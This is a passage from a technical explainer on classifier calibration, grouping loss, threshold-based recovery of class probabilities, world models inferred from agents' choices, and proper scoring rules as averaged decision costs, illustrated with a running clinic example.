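where V_min is c(t − c) if c is below t and (1 − c)(c − t) otherwise. V_min is the largest variance that the probabilities can have while all staying on the same side of the threshold. With c = 0.35 and t = 0.5, the most spread-out case has 70% of the inputs at exactly 0.5 and 30% at 0, which gives a variance of 0.0525. If the variance is larger than that, some inputs must be on the other side, and the rule must be wrong about them.

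The merging forecaster predicts 0.35 for both group A, whose true class probability is 0.1, and group C, whose true class probability is 0.6. The two groups are equal in size, so the variance of the true probability among these patients is 0.25² = 0.0625. At equal costs of 1, the lower bound on their average regret is 2 × (0.0625 − 0.0525) = 0.02, and the upper bound is √(0.0625 + 0.0225) − 0.15 ≈ 0.14. The actual regret is 0.10, because the rule's expected cost is 0.2 above the optimum for each patient in C and equal to it for those in A. Averaged over the whole clinic, the regret is 0.05, which is the gap between 75% and 70% accuracy.

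The same group's regret is very different at other thresholds. In the table below, the two costs always add up to 2, as in the case just described.

| Threshold | Lower bound | Actual regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Grouping does the most harm when the threshold equals the observed frequency. V_min is then zero, so any variation in the true class probabilities causes some regret. When the threshold is farther from the observed frequency, the same variation may cause none, because all the patients' probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. Miscalibration that puts a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold, however, causes more regret the farther the observed frequency is from the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues conclude that grouping is the main concern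 for cases whose recalibrated forecasts are close to the threshold, and that miscalibration is the main concern for the others, if it changes any decisions there.

The bounds hold without assumptions about the model or the data. The lower bound is the best possible for any given c and V, and the upper bound is the best possible when the threshold is 0.5. But they can be far apart, and in the middle of that range they leave much uncertainty about the actual regret.

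### Measuring something nobody can observe

Estimating c is fairly easy because it only requires counting labels among inputs with similar forecasts. Estimating V is much harder. Gao and colleagues prove that if every input occurs with probability below 1/(10n²), no test on n labelled examples can reliably tell a model whose forecasts equal the true class probabilities from one whose forecasts are far off on average. With 1,000 examples, this applies when every input has a probability below one in 10 million, which is typical of photographs or texts.

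When a test set almost never contains the same input twice, it may not show whether calibrated probabilities are right for each input. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to thousands of different patients. The forecasts are exactly right if each patient has a 40% chance of infection. They are wrong for every patient if the inputs fully determine infection, with 40% of the patients certain to be infected and the rest certain not to be. If the infected patients are scattered without any pattern, a sample with one label per patient looks the same in both cases.

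Patterns in real data usually make it possible to estimate part of the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) sort cases into bins by forecast and train a decision tree on half of the data to divide each bin into regions with different frequencies of yes. They then measure the frequencies on the other half. If a bin with a forecast of 0.7 contains two equally large regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the variance within the bin is at least 0.01. The method also corrects for random variation in small regions and the mixing of different forecasts in one bin, both of which would exaggerate the estimate. The result is a lower limit because the method cannot detect variation inside the regions.

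They applied this method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, they found little or no grouping loss. On a set of 30,000 unusual renditions, such as paintings, tattoos and origami, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. After recalibration, a small ConvNeXt was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident in one part of the data and underconfident in another. A language model that sorted questions by topic had detectable grouping loss on five topics that were new to it, but not on the five it had trained on. A classifier's calibration on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to its grouping loss on unfamiliar data.

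Recalibration cannot fix this because it gives the same new forecast to all inputs that had the same old one. Some methods can even add grouping loss. *Isotonic regression*, a common method, finds the new forecasts with the lowest squared error on the labels, subject to the rule that a higher old forecast never gets a lower new one. For the near-miss forecaster, the observed frequency is higher at 0.49 than at 0.51, so isotonic regression would change both forecasts to 0.5. The clinic could then no longer tell groups B and C apart, and its accuracy would be 70% instead of 75%.

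### An experiment with hate-speech detectors

In 2025, Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their regret estimates on software that flags hate speech. Missing hate speech damages a platform's reputation, and removing harmless posts drives away content and users. Each platform decides how to weigh these harms, so the experiment covered 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. It used six existing models and 14 datasets, some of which combined others.

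They compared nine ways of correcting the models. Five were forms of recalibration, including isotonic regression and *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. The other four also used the model's internal representation of the text. *Fine-tuning* refitted the model's last layer, and two versions of *stacking* trained a second model on the representation and the original forecast. The last, which they call GLAR, replaced each forecast with the observed frequency in its decision-tree region, described above.

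The estimated miscalibration regret predicted well how much a model would gain from recalibration. For isotonic regression, a straight-line relation between the two explained 88% of the variation in the gain (r² = 0.88). Four ordinary measures of calibration error predicted the gain very poorly for all five recalibration methods. They cannot track it because a calibration error is the same at every decision threshold, while the gain changes with the threshold. In the clinic example, at a threshold of 0.5, recalibrating the exaggerating forecaster, which has an average calibration error of 0.235, gains nothing, while recalibrating the near-miss forecaster, with an error of 0.055, gains 0.10. At a threshold of 0.2, the exaggerating forecaster gains 0.25 and the near-miss forecaster gains nothing.

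Grouping regret was harder to estimate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used the midpoint between their two bounds, which explained about half of the variation in how much the four more powerful methods gained beyond recalibration (r² of about 0.5). Neither the Brier score nor any calibration error explained more than a tenth. The methods usually gained more than the estimate, as one would expect if the decision trees find only some of the grouping loss. The sum of the estimated miscalibration and grouping regrets explained the total gain from fine-tuning better (r² of 0.83) than miscalibration regret alone (0.6).

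Isotonic regression was the most useful recalibration method and the fastest, so more elaborate recalibration was not worthwhile. Fine-tuning and stacking led to better decisions but took far more computing time. Stacking with one type of decision tree took about 10 million times as long as isotonic regression. GLAR was faster than fine-tuning and stacking but improved decisions less.

These results suggest that anyone deploying a classifier should first estimate the regret from miscalibration and the regret from grouping for the actual costs. If most of the regret comes from miscalibration, recalibration is the next step. If most of it comes from grouping, the next step is to compare the possible gain with the resources that further training would require. If both are small but the decisions are still not good enough, only more informative inputs will help.

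### Calibration within subgroups

A calibrated model may be too pessimistic about one kind of patient and too optimistic about another. *Multicalibration*, an idea from research on fairness, requires the forecasts to be calibrated within every subgroup in a chosen collection, and the subgroups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that for any collection of large subgroups there is a model that approximately satisfies this requirement and is only slightly more complex than the description of the subgroups.

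Suppose that groups A and B in the clinic are younger patients and C and D are older ones. The merging forecaster is calibrated overall but not within these age groups. Only 10% of the younger patients with a forecast of 0.35 are infected, compared with 60% of the older ones. Correcting this gives A and C their true probabilities, and the model becomes the exact forecaster. Calibrating the constant forecaster within each age group produces forecasts of 0.25 for younger patients and 0.75 for older ones. These are still wrong for every group, but they lead to the best decisions when the two kinds of error are equally serious.

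Whether requiring calibration within subgroups helps depends on which subgroups are chosen. If A and C were men and B and D women, the merging forecaster would already be calibrated for each sex, so this requirement would not improve it.

Multicalibration strengthens the guarantee about decisions too. If forecasts are calibrated both inside and outside a subgroup, then among the inputs with forecast p the frequency of yes is p whether or not they belong to the subgroup. Knowing membership would not change the best action, so acting on the forecast is at least as good as any rule that uses both the forecast and membership, including "yes for members, no for everyone else", however the two kinds of error are weighted. Gopalan and Hu describe a more general result, called *omniprediction*, in which a model that is multicalibrated for a rich class of subgroups can compete with the best rule in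 that class under many loss functions at once.

Users may not know which subgroups to list. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains decision trees on the features and the current forecast to correct the model's forecasts, then repeats this with the corrected forecasts. It stops when the log loss on separate data no longer improves, to avoid fitting noise. Meta uses the method on hundreds of models. In live tests it did significantly better than Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models, and on another platform it improved the log loss of 88.7% of more than 120 models. Platt scaling only maps each existing forecast to a new value, so some of the method's advantage over it presumably came from reducing grouping loss.

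A separate correction step also uses up data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which, on some benchmarks, training a model and applying ordinary calibration, such as isotonic regression, gave better multicalibration than setting aside part of the data for a special multicalibration step. Limited data is also a problem for GLAR. With unlimited data, dividing the inputs more finely never makes its decisions worse, but with limited data the frequencies in small regions are unreliable.

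### Estimating the lowest achievable error

Grouping loss also distorts estimates of how hard a task is. The Bayes error is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). Replacing η(x) with calibrated forecasts in this formula gives the error rate that the forecasts can achieve, which is higher than the Bayes error by exactly the grouping regret at equal costs. For the merging forecaster it is 0.30, while the Bayes error is 0.25. A team that mistook 0.30 for the Bayes error might stop improving its model too early.

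Ushio and colleagues, whose example of two non-overlapping classes had an estimated Bayes error of 50% instead of zero, also show when calibration corrects the estimate. They start with one real label and an imperfect probability for each input, such as a human labeller's confidence. If the imperfect probabilities rank the inputs in the same order as the true class probabilities, isotonic regression gives an estimate that converges to the Bayes error as the number of inputs n grows. The error of the estimate shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to a constant. If the probabilities also contain random noise, the upper bound on the error grows in proportion to the size of the noise.

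The ranking condition works because inputs with different true class probabilities never share a forecast, so there is no grouping loss. The exaggerating forecaster meets the condition, and isotonic regression on its forecasts would recover the correct error of 0.25. The merging forecaster fails it because it gives group C a lower forecast than group B.

Ushio and colleagues tested several calibration methods on six real datasets. Because the true Bayes error (the lowest achievable error rate) was unknown, they added known amounts of label noise and scored each method by how well its estimates followed the change (lower is better). On a set of clothing pictures, isotonic regression scored 0.0024. Histogram binning scored 0.0025 with 10 bins but 0.0083 with 25, and its 25-bin estimate of the Bayes error was well above the error rate of a network they had trained on the same pictures. Isotonic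 regression was among the best three of ten methods on five of the six datasets, and Platt scaling, which their theorem does not cover, was among the best three on all six.

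## When decisions at many different costs determine the probabilities

Claim 2 is false for decisions at a single threshold but true for a model that makes the Bayes-optimal decision at every threshold. Anyone who can vary the costs and observe such a model's decisions can work out the true class probability of every input without seeing any forecasts.

### Ten thresholds instead of one

Suppose the clinic can find out the best decision for group B at ten thresholds: 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. At the lowest threshold, a missed infection is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and at the highest the reverse holds. The true probability is 0.4, so the best decision is yes at the four thresholds below 0.4 and no at the other six. The share of yes decisions is therefore 0.4, the same as the probability. Groups A, C and D get a yes at one, six and nine thresholds, so their shares also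 match their probabilities.

In general, the best answer at threshold t is yes when η(x) is greater than t. If the thresholds cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, the share of them that lie below η(x) is η(x) itself. In symbols,

η(x) = ∫₀¹ 1[η(x) > t] dt,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

With finitely many thresholds, the match is only approximate. A probability of 0.36 would also get four yes answers out of ten, and the estimate would be off by 0.04. If n thresholds sit at the midpoints of n equal intervals, as here, the error is at most 1/(2n), or 0.05 for ten thresholds. Placing the ten thresholds at 1/11, 2/11, …, 10/11 and estimating the probability as the midpoint between the last yes and the first no reduces the maximum error to 1/22, or about 0.045. No other placement has a smaller maximum error, because ten thresholds divide the range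 into eleven intervals, at least one is 1/11 wide or wider, and the decisions are the same for every probability inside it.

An observer interested in only one input can ask fewer questions by choosing each threshold after seeing the previous answer. If the observer starts at 0.5 and halves the remaining interval each time, ten questions are enough to locate the probability to within 0.001. The range of thresholds matters as well as their number. With thresholds only between 0.3 and 0.7, the observer could locate the probabilities for groups B and C, but would learn only that A's is below 0.3 and D's is above 0.7.

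The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts yes whenever its forecast exceeds the threshold. If its forecast for some input differs from η(x), the model makes the wrong decision for that input at every threshold between the two. The exaggerating forecaster makes the wrong decision for group B at thresholds from 0.02 to 0.4, and the merging forecaster, although calibrated, makes the wrong decision for group C from 0.35 to 0.6. Only the exact forecaster makes the best decision for every group at every threshold.

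Sweeping the thresholds with the exaggerating forecaster would return 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99, which are its own forecasts. A sweep recovers whatever probabilities the decisions are based on, and these are the true class probabilities only if the decisions are optimal.

### Reading beliefs from bets

Philosophers and statisticians applied this idea to people long before anyone applied it to classifiers. In the essay "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey argued that the strength of a belief shows in how far a person is prepared to act on it. If someone is indifferent between a sure outcome worth 30 and a bet worth 100 if it rains and 0 if it does not, Ramsey would put their degree of belief in rain at 0.3. Bruno de Finetti used prices instead. If a person's fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains is 60p, their probability of rain is 0.6. If they would also pay 50p for a ticket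 that pays £1 if it stays dry, they are being inconsistent, because the two tickets together cost £1.10 and pay exactly £1 whatever the weather.

We can infer a person's beliefs from their choices only if we know how much they value the outcomes, and money is an imperfect measure of that. Suppose someone has £100 and values money by its square root, so that £400 is worth twice as much to them as £100. They would pay at most £43.75 for a ticket with an even chance of paying £100, and an observer who equated value with money would infer a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.5. Ramsey's solution was to measure values first, using bets on a proposition that the person considers equally likely to be true or false and does not otherwise care about.

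Using a single prize also avoids the problem. The person chooses between winning the prize if it rains and winning it if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 35 of the urn's 100 balls are red. This choice is a decision at a threshold of 0.35, and it doesn't depend on the size of the prize or the person's attitude to money. Changing the number of red balls gives the other thresholds.

This still assumes that the prize is worth as much in the rain as in the dry. The American statistician Leonard Savage made a similar assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency behaves as if maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. Without the assumption, observing someone's choices is not enough to separate their beliefs from their values. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has a 40% chance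 of infection, but privately considers missed infections four times as bad as the hospital's table of costs implies. If the hospital varied its table, the doctor would say yes at every official threshold below 0.73. A doctor who accepted the table and put the chance at 73% would make exactly the same choices.

Even when the beliefs are identifiable, they may be wrong. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that one can use Savage's theorem to fit beliefs to an agent's behaviour without learning whether the agent knows anything about its environment. The paper adds that it may be possible to fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random.

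### Training a classifier at every cost

The doctor's problem does not arise for a classifier, because whoever trains it chooses the costs. Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Estimating Class Membership Probabilities using Classifier Learners*, used this to get probabilities from any program that can learn to classify. Their method, Probing, trains one classifier for each of a set of thresholds. For threshold t, it gives each training example labeled yes a weight of 1 − t and each one labeled no a weight of t, and trains the classifier to minimize the weighted error. A missed case then costs 1 − t and a false alarm costs t, so the best classifier predicts yes when η(x) is above t. Probing estimates the probability for a new input as the share of the classifiers that predict yes.

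Some learning programs cannot handle weights. For these, one can keep each example with a probability equal to its weight, which at t = 0.2 leaves 80% of the yes examples and 20% of the no examples. A single classifier can also cover every threshold. Langford and Beygelzimer, in *Sensitive Error Correcting Output Codes*, describe the standard trick of adding the threshold to each example as an extra input and training on all the data.

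Separately trained classifiers can give inconsistent outputs. For group B, they might output yes at thresholds 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.45, and no at every other threshold, including 0.25. Two of these outputs are wrong, but the share of yes outputs is still 0.4. Langford and Zadrozny sort the outputs so that every yes comes at the lowest thresholds. *Calibrating sufficiently* notes that taking the share has the same effect.

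The guarantee for Probing follows from what a wrong answer costs. With these weights, a wrong answer at threshold t adds |η(x) − t| to the expected cost at input x. To move the share of yes answers away from η(x) by an amount d, the classifiers have to be wrong on thresholds that make up at least a fraction d of the range. Langford and Beygelzimer imagine an adversary who wants to distort the estimate as cheaply as possible. This adversary would choose the thresholds right next to η(x), where the costs of an error run from 0 up to d and add up to ∫₀ᵈ u du = d²/2. Any distortion of size d therefore causes an average regret of at least d²/2 at that input. Averaging over the inputs gives

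average of (estimate − η(x))² ≤ 2 × regret averaged over all thresholds.

An average regret of 0.005 thus guarantees a root mean squared error of at most 0.1, and guaranteeing at most 0.05 requires a quarter of that regret. *Calibrating sufficiently* proves that the two sides are equal when the answers are consistent, with every yes at a lower threshold than every no, so the factor 2 can't be improved.

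Langford and Zadrozny stress that this bound averages over the thresholds, so a few bad classifiers do limited harm. If one classifier out of 100 is wrong about every input, it moves each estimate by only 0.01. They also stress that the bound uses regret instead of the error rate, so it stays useful when labels are noisy. In the clinic, the best rule at equal costs is wrong for 25% of patients, so a bound based on errors would be nearly useless. *Machine Learning Reductions*, a page listing work on converting one learning problem into another, calls Probing the first example of a reduction for regret.

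### Combining decisions from different models

Unlike recalibration, Probing can remove grouping loss, because each classifier uses the whole input. *Calibrating sufficiently* also applies the idea to combining existing models, using one model's decisions below a threshold and another's above it.

A version with two switches works well for the merging and exaggerating forecasters. The merging forecaster has lower or equal regret at thresholds below 0.25 and above 0.6, and the exaggerating forecaster has lower or equal regret between them. Using each model's decisions in the range where it does at least as well gives the following shares of yes answers.

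| Model | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True class probability* | *0.1* | *0.4* | *0.6* | *0.9* | |
| Merging | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.031 |
| Exaggerating | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.076 |
| Combined | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.011 |

The combined model is closer to the true probabilities than either original model. At equal costs, it is also right for 75% of patients, unlike the merging forecaster. In practice, one would have to find the switching points from labelled data. This is possible because comparing the average costs of two models at a threshold requires labels but not η.

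Support vector machines can also benefit, because a single machine trained with the hinge loss can't separate groups C and D, but one trained with a threshold of 0.75 would classify C as no and D as yes. *Linear Algorithms for Robust and Scalable Nonparametric Multiclass Probability Estimation* (2022) describes a method that trains a series of weighted machines and estimates the probability as the midpoint of the interval where the classification switches. *A Note on Posterior Probability Estimation for Classifiers* (2019) proposes a similar method for any classifier, which rebuilds it at different ratios of yes to no examples. If the learning method penalises complexity, the total weight of the examples stays fixed, presumably because the penalty would otherwise have more influence at some ratios than at others.

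With more than two classes, running one sweep per class could leave all the regret on a single class, so Langford and Beygelzimer run sweeps on groups of classes instead. Suppose a patient is healthy with probability 0.5, has a viral infection with probability 0.4, a bacterial one with probability 0.1 and a fungal one with probability 0. To find p, the probability that the patient is healthy, the method uses sweeps to estimate the probability that the patient is healthy or has a viral infection (0.9), is healthy or has a bacterial one (0.6), is healthy or has a fungal one (0.5), or is in any of the four classes (1). Each of the other classes is in half of these groups, so the average, 0.75, equals (1 + p)/2, which gives p = 0.5. The method needs fewer than 2k groups for k classes, and an average classification regret of ε guarantees a squared error of at most 4ε for each class probability,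 however many classes there are.

### How many classifiers it takes

*Predicting Conditional Quantiles via Reduction to Classification* (Langford, Oliveira and Zadrozny, 2012) tests a closely related method called Quanting. It estimates quantiles, such as the income that 90% of people with a given age, job and education stay below. For each t, a classifier predicts whether that income is above t, and the estimate is the average of the predictions.

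The Quanting experiments used 100 classifiers on each of four datasets (incomes, donations to a charity, and house prices in California and Boston) and picked the thresholds with the same adaptive scheme as Probing. In the two cases where the loss was measured as classifiers were added, it stopped improving at about 50. In theory, n evenly spaced thresholds add a term of 1/n to the error bound, so 50 would add 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quanting with decision trees had the lowest loss on incomes and Californian house prices. On donations, ordinary linear quantile regression was better for two of the three quantiles, because one input had a strong linear relation to the amount given. Training took at most 8 minutes, while a competing kernel method needed more than an hour on the larger datasets, even with only 3,000 examples.

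These results support using many thresholds, although Quanting predicts amounts rather than class probabilities. But Probing needs a learning program that responds to the weights. Elkan found that the class balance has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, which suggests that Probing may work poorly with them. If a classifier's answers barely change as t goes from 0.05 to 0.95, the share of yes answers will be close to 0 or 1 for most inputs, and the average regret will be large.

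Where possible, training once with a proper loss is simpler than probing, because the loss already rewards good decisions at every threshold. Probing is mainly useful for programs that output only decisions, and as a proof that good enough decisions at many costs determine the probabilities.

### Forecasts that nobody gains by reinterpreting

A parallel theorem about forecasts also has a condition that covers decision makers with every possible set of costs. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove a version of Gopalan and Hu's equivalence between calibration and taking forecasts at face value. Their version applies to forecasts made day by day and does not assume that the outcomes follow any probability distribution.

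In Foster and Hart's setting, a decision maker takes the action that would be best if the day's forecast were correct. Afterwards, one can find, for each forecast, the single action that would have been best across all the days with that forecast, given what happened. The decision maker's regret is the average amount they would have gained by switching to those actions. Foster and Hart prove that this regret vanishes in the long run for every decision maker with bounded payoffs if and only if the forecasts are calibrated.

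The proof turns each decision problem into a scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the loss from the action it leads to. This rule is proper, because a correct forecast leads to the best action. Under this rule, the distance between the forecasts and the observed frequencies equals the decision maker's regret. If M bounds how much the payoffs can vary, the regret is at most M times the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and frequency. With M = 1 and an average squared gap of 0.0004, nobody can gain more than 0.02 by reinterpreting the forecasts. The other direction is easier to prove, because a decision maker who has to name a probability, with the squared error as the loss, has no regret only if the average squared gap is zero.

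Foster and Hart consider every set of payoffs but get only calibration, because they compare the decision maker only with rules that see the forecast. The threshold sweep yields the true class probabilities because it requires decisions as good as those of the best rule that sees the input. When the merging forecaster gives a probability of 0.35, a clinic that also knew whether the patient belonged to group A or C could make better decisions at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.6.

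A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing nothing about the true probabilities. Foster and Hart recall Foster and Vohra's surprising 1998 result that some forecasting method is guaranteed to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes.

Two calibrated forecasters can also suit different users. The calibrated model that forecasts 0.25 for groups A and B and 0.75 for C and D has a smaller average squared error than the merging forecaster (0.0225 against 0.031) and leads to better decisions at equal costs. But if a false alarm costs 4 and a miss costs 1, only group D should get a yes. Because this model never forecasts more than 0.75, a clinic using it would send everybody home, with a regret of 0.125. The merging forecaster's decisions would be optimal.

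Foster and Hart have a counterexample of the same kind for *calibeating*, their word for matching a given forecaster's ability to sort the cases while also being calibrated. They construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts where one calibeats the other under squared error but not under another bounded proper scoring rule. Calibrating on the combination of both forecasts fixes this. In the clinic, the pairs (0.25, 0.35), (0.25, 0.4), (0.75, 0.35) and (0.75, 0.9) each belong to a single group, so replacing each pair with its observed frequency gives the exact forecaster. In general the combination will not separate every group, but Foster and Hart prove that forecasts calibrated this way leave no decision maker with regret, and that anyone who uses them can ignore the original forecaster without loss.

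### From an agent's goals to the workings of its world

Richens and colleagues extend the argument to agents that act over many steps in an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action in a state, each possible next state follows with a fixed *transition probability*. An agent is a rule that chooses the next action given a goal and everything that has happened so far. They ask whether someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities, which together make up a model of the world.

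Suppose a robot can open a stiff door with probability 0.4 each time it pushes. It can meet its goal either by pressing button A and then opening the door at most r times in ten attempts, or by pressing button B and then opening it more than r times. When r = 3, the probability of at most r openings is 0.38 and the probability of more than r is 0.62, so a capable robot presses B. When r = 4, the probability of at most r openings is 0.63, so the robot presses A. An observer who raises r from 0 to 10 and notes where the robot changes buttons can estimate the door's probability from the button presses alone, much as raising the threshold gave an estimate in the clinic.

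The robot need not be perfect. Richens and colleagues assume only that its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. If this holds for all goals with up to n steps in sequence, the error in the estimate of a transition probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door and n = 101, the bound is 0.07 if the robot always does as well as possible, and 0.10 if it succeeds only half as often as it could. With n = 10,001, even the second robot's choices determine the probability to within 0.01. The probabilities of rare events are harder to determine. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is 0.0045 for the perfect robot, more than four times the probability itself, so an agent can be very competent at these goals without an accurate estimate of how rare the event is.

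The choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals, meaning goals about the next state, give no information about any transition probability. Suppose all actions have the same effects. Then every choice is optimal for every immediate goal, whatever the probability of reaching a given state, so no pattern of choices rules out any value of that probability from 0 to 1.

The clinic's immediate decisions can determine η(x) because each one compares it with a known cost. An agent with immediate goals, by contrast, only compares one unknown probability with another. Goals with repeated attempts provide known numbers for comparison, which come from the arithmetic of ten attempts.

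Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth they tried, their agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent became able to handle longer goals. This suggests that average competence may be enough to recover the probabilities, at least in an environment this small.

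The theorem shows that the transition probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues stress that it does not show that the agent uses them to plan. In a variant they mention, the agent is competent only by the standards of its own model of the world. The same procedure then returns the agent's model, right or wrong, as the threshold sweep did with the exaggerating forecaster. The variant needs weaker assumptions than Savage's theorem, because the agent has to reveal only its favourite action, not a complete ranking.

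### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers agents that never choose at random and can always see their state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, provided δ is below 1/2. Some such condition is needed when goals offer two options. A robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed with probability 1/2, which is always at least half of the best possible, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices.

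The extension to hidden states surprisingly holds even for an agent that can see nothing at all, because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. A blind robot wandering at random will eventually reach the door as often as necessary, so it needs to know the door's probability only when it chooses a button. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of to the true states, since a blind agent could then be optimal while knowing nothing. It might also fail if delays were penalized. Real agents usually work under time pressure and from incomplete observations, so we can learn less about them from the theorem than the paper's title suggests.

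Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask whether the robot would rather try to open the door r times in a row or fail to open it ten times in a row. Ten failures have a probability of 0.0060, five successes 0.0102 and six successes 0.0041. The robot therefore chooses the successes up to r = 5 and the failures from r = 6. Its choices at r = 5 and r = 6 alone place the probability of opening the door between 0.38 and 0.41. With n repetitions, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

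Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is competent at all goals up to some depth. They prove that an agent which is not optimal, and which chooses by looking only at its current state, can't meet any fixed failure rate below 1 at all depths. Agents with a memory are outside this proof. Their alternative is to test one transition at a time, with goals that depend on no other transition. The agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts, and the first is more likely when P is below (r + 1)/(n + 1). These are the evenly spaced thresholds from the start of the section, 1/11, 2/11 and so on when n is 10, and the estimate is again the midpoint of the interval where the answer switches. The error is at most

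1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For the door and ten attempts, this is 0.045 for a perfect agent and 0.087 for one with δ = 0.1.

The procedure also certifies which transitions an agent has mastered, by checking whether the true transition probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. This check requires knowing the true probability, so it can audit an agent in an environment that engineers already understand. In an unfamiliar environment, the observer would have to trust that the agent was competent, just as the clinic would have to trust that a classifier's decisions were optimal before inferring true class probabilities from them.

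## What accuracy, calibration error and scoring rules each measure

A model that makes the best decision at every threshold must encode the true class probabilities, but few users need decisions at every threshold. Most measures of a classifier reflect the loss from its decisions at some thresholds and give little or no weight to the others. Two measures can therefore rank the same models differently without either being wrong. Calibration error is not a measure of this kind, because its definition doesn't include decision losses.

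To put the measures on one scale, let a false alarm cost c and a missed case cost 1 − c. The best threshold is then c/(c + 1 − c) = c. These costs fit a clinic where treating anyone costs c and leaving an infection untreated costs 1. Treating an uninfected patient wastes c, while sending home an infected one loses 1 but saves the c that treatment would have cost, for a net loss of 1 − c. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this cost model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

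### Accuracy and the threshold of 0.5

When c is 0.5, every error costs 0.5, so the average cost is half the error rate. Hence

accuracy = 1 − 2 × (average cost at the threshold 0.5).

Accuracy ranks models correctly when both kinds of error are equally bad for the user. It can't distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of 0.5, such as 0.51 and 0.99. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) therefore describes the error rate as proper but not strictly proper.

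Accuracy stops being proper if a clinic computes it at a threshold other than 0.5. Suppose a missed infection is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the clinic treats everyone with a forecast above 0.2. With the exact forecaster, it treats groups B, C and D, and its decisions match the labels of 70% of patients. With the exaggerating forecaster, it sends group B home, and its decisions match 75%. The exaggerating forecaster has the higher accuracy, although its probabilities are wrong and it leads to worse decisions by the clinic's own weighting of errors.

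Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, found that every measure that counts right and wrong classifications at a single threshold is improper at clinically relevant thresholds other than 0.5 or the overall frequency of the event. They assessed 32 measures on whether each was proper, and whether it either described purely statistical performance or weighted errors by their consequences. Seventeen measures met both criteria and fourteen met one. Only the F1 score, which combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true cases found, met neither.

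### The Brier score and log loss as averages of cost

The formulas for the Brier score and log loss contain no thresholds, but both scores are averages of decision costs. Take a single case with forecast f. If its label is yes, the decision is a miss at every threshold c above f, and each miss costs 1 − c. Adding up these costs gives

∫ from f to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − f)²/2.

If the label is no, the decision is a false alarm at every threshold below f, at a cost of c each time:

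∫ from 0 to f of c dc = f²/2.

Either way the total is half the squared error, and averaging over cases gives

average cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1 = ½ × Brier score.

Log loss comes from the same sum with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) on each threshold. The weight cancels one factor in each integral, which leaves the two halves of log loss. A yes case contributes the integral of 1/c from f to 1, which is −ln f, and a no case contributes the integral of 1/(1 − c) from 0 to f, which is −ln(1 − f). The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, 6.25 at 0.2 and about 101 at 0.01, so log loss depends heavily on decisions where one error is far worse than the other. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked this identity in a simulated betting game. For every forecasting rule tested, the weighted area between its cost curve and an ideal forecaster's matched its betting losses to four decimal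 places.

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Schervish (1989) with showing that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of this kind. Conversely, any non-negative weighting of the thresholds gives a proper score, which is strictly proper if every range of thresholds gets some weight.

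The average cost is half the Brier score, but the factor of one half is easy to lose. Flores and colleagues state in their main text that the two are equal, though the proof in their appendix ends with twice the average cost. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) has the correct version. The constant forecaster can be used to check it. A clinic that relies on this forecaster treats everyone when c is below 0.5, at a cost of 0.5c per patient, and nobody when c is above 0.5, at a cost of 0.5(1 − c). The average cost is 0.125, and the Brier score is 0.25. The factor never changes a ranking, but it matters when converting scores into money. If an untreated infection costs £1,000, lowering the Brier score by 0.01 saves £5 per patient, averaged over all treatment prices from £0 to £1,000.

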